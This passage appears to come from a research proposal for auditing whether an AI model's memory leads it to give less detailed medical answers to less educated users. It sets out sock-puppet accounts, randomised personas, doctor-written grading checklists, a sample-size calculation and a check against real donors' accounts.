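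The auditor would keep only opening messages that make sense on their own and rewrite them in neutral language. Testing these first through the API, with and without a pasted line about education, can identify promising questions. The final set of 20 should also include some questions chosen at random, because otherwise it would exaggerate the typical effect.

Before anyone sees an answer, doctors then write a checklist of ten points for each question, such as the maximum dose, the warning signs and when to seek help. Answer length would be a poor measure, because a short, plain answer can contain everything a patient needs. Graders shouldn't know which account an answer came from, and if a language model does the grading, people should check a sample. In the OpenAI study, GPT-4o and human raters agreed only moderately on which of two answers used simpler language, with a correlation of 0.48.

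#### Survey data supply the personas

The personas' ages, jobs and families can come from census data, as in the study of X. Morosini and colleagues matched education to each persona's age, gender and race, which is realistic, but here the auditor needs to assign it at random. For example, one version of a 45-year-old shop manager would have left school at 16, and another would have a history degree. Both are plausible, and a history degree gives the assistant no good reason to use more medical detail.

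People also reveal their education through their writing, so each version would come in two styles, one with standard spelling and one with frequent mistakes, making four kinds of account. The test questions would be identical across all four.

#### Sock puppets supply the causal test

The auditor builds each account's history in the consumer product, then sends each test question from all the accounts at the same time. The auditor should wait until after the last question to look at the memory page and ask the assistant what it knows about the user's education, because asking earlier would draw attention to that trait.

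How many accounts does this take? Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the checklist score and $\delta$ the smallest difference worth detecting. The number of independent answers per group is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the smallest difference that matters is half a point, $n$ is 251. With 20 questions per account and a correlation of 0.2 between answers from the same account, each group needs 1,204 answers, or 61 accounts. The design with two levels of education and two styles uses every account in both comparisons, so 124 accounts are enough, with 31 for each combination of education and style. That is far more than any published audit of an assistant's memory has used, but about a ninth of the number that Morosini and colleagues ran on X.

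#### Donors' own accounts supply the check against real users

Simulated users can provoke stronger reactions than real ones, as they did in Wang, Ho and Koyejo's study. The auditor should therefore also recruit donors, ask about their education, and question the donors' own assistants with memory on and off. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recorded only their donors' age and gender, so the auditor would need new donors.

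The audit measures how much the score changes when memory is switched on, and compares that change between donors with and without a degree. With 20 questions in each memory setting, about 36 donors per group could be enough to detect a half-point difference, if the effect of memory varies between donors with a standard deviation of half a point. Even if the audit finds a difference, something else in the donors' histories might have caused it, so the audit also needs the sock puppets.

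Donors should get only the general questions, which are less likely to leave false medical details in their accounts. Their results then have to be compared with the sock puppets' answers to general questions only.

| Sock puppets with less education | Less educated donors, with memory on | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail | Less detail | The assistant reacts to signs of education, and this reaches real users |
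| Less detail | No difference | The assistant can react this way, but real histories seldom trigger it |
| No difference | Less detail | Something else in the donors' histories matters, such as their jobs or illnesses |
| No difference | No difference | Any average effect is probably smaller than half a point |

If the sock puppets get less detailed answers but the donors don't, the personas may be mentioning their education too often. A persona might mention leaving school at 16 in one of a dozen conversations, while a real user may mention it once in several hundred. The auditor can check this by counting how often education comes up in donors' chats and saved memories, then repeat the test with histories that mention it as rarely as real ones do.
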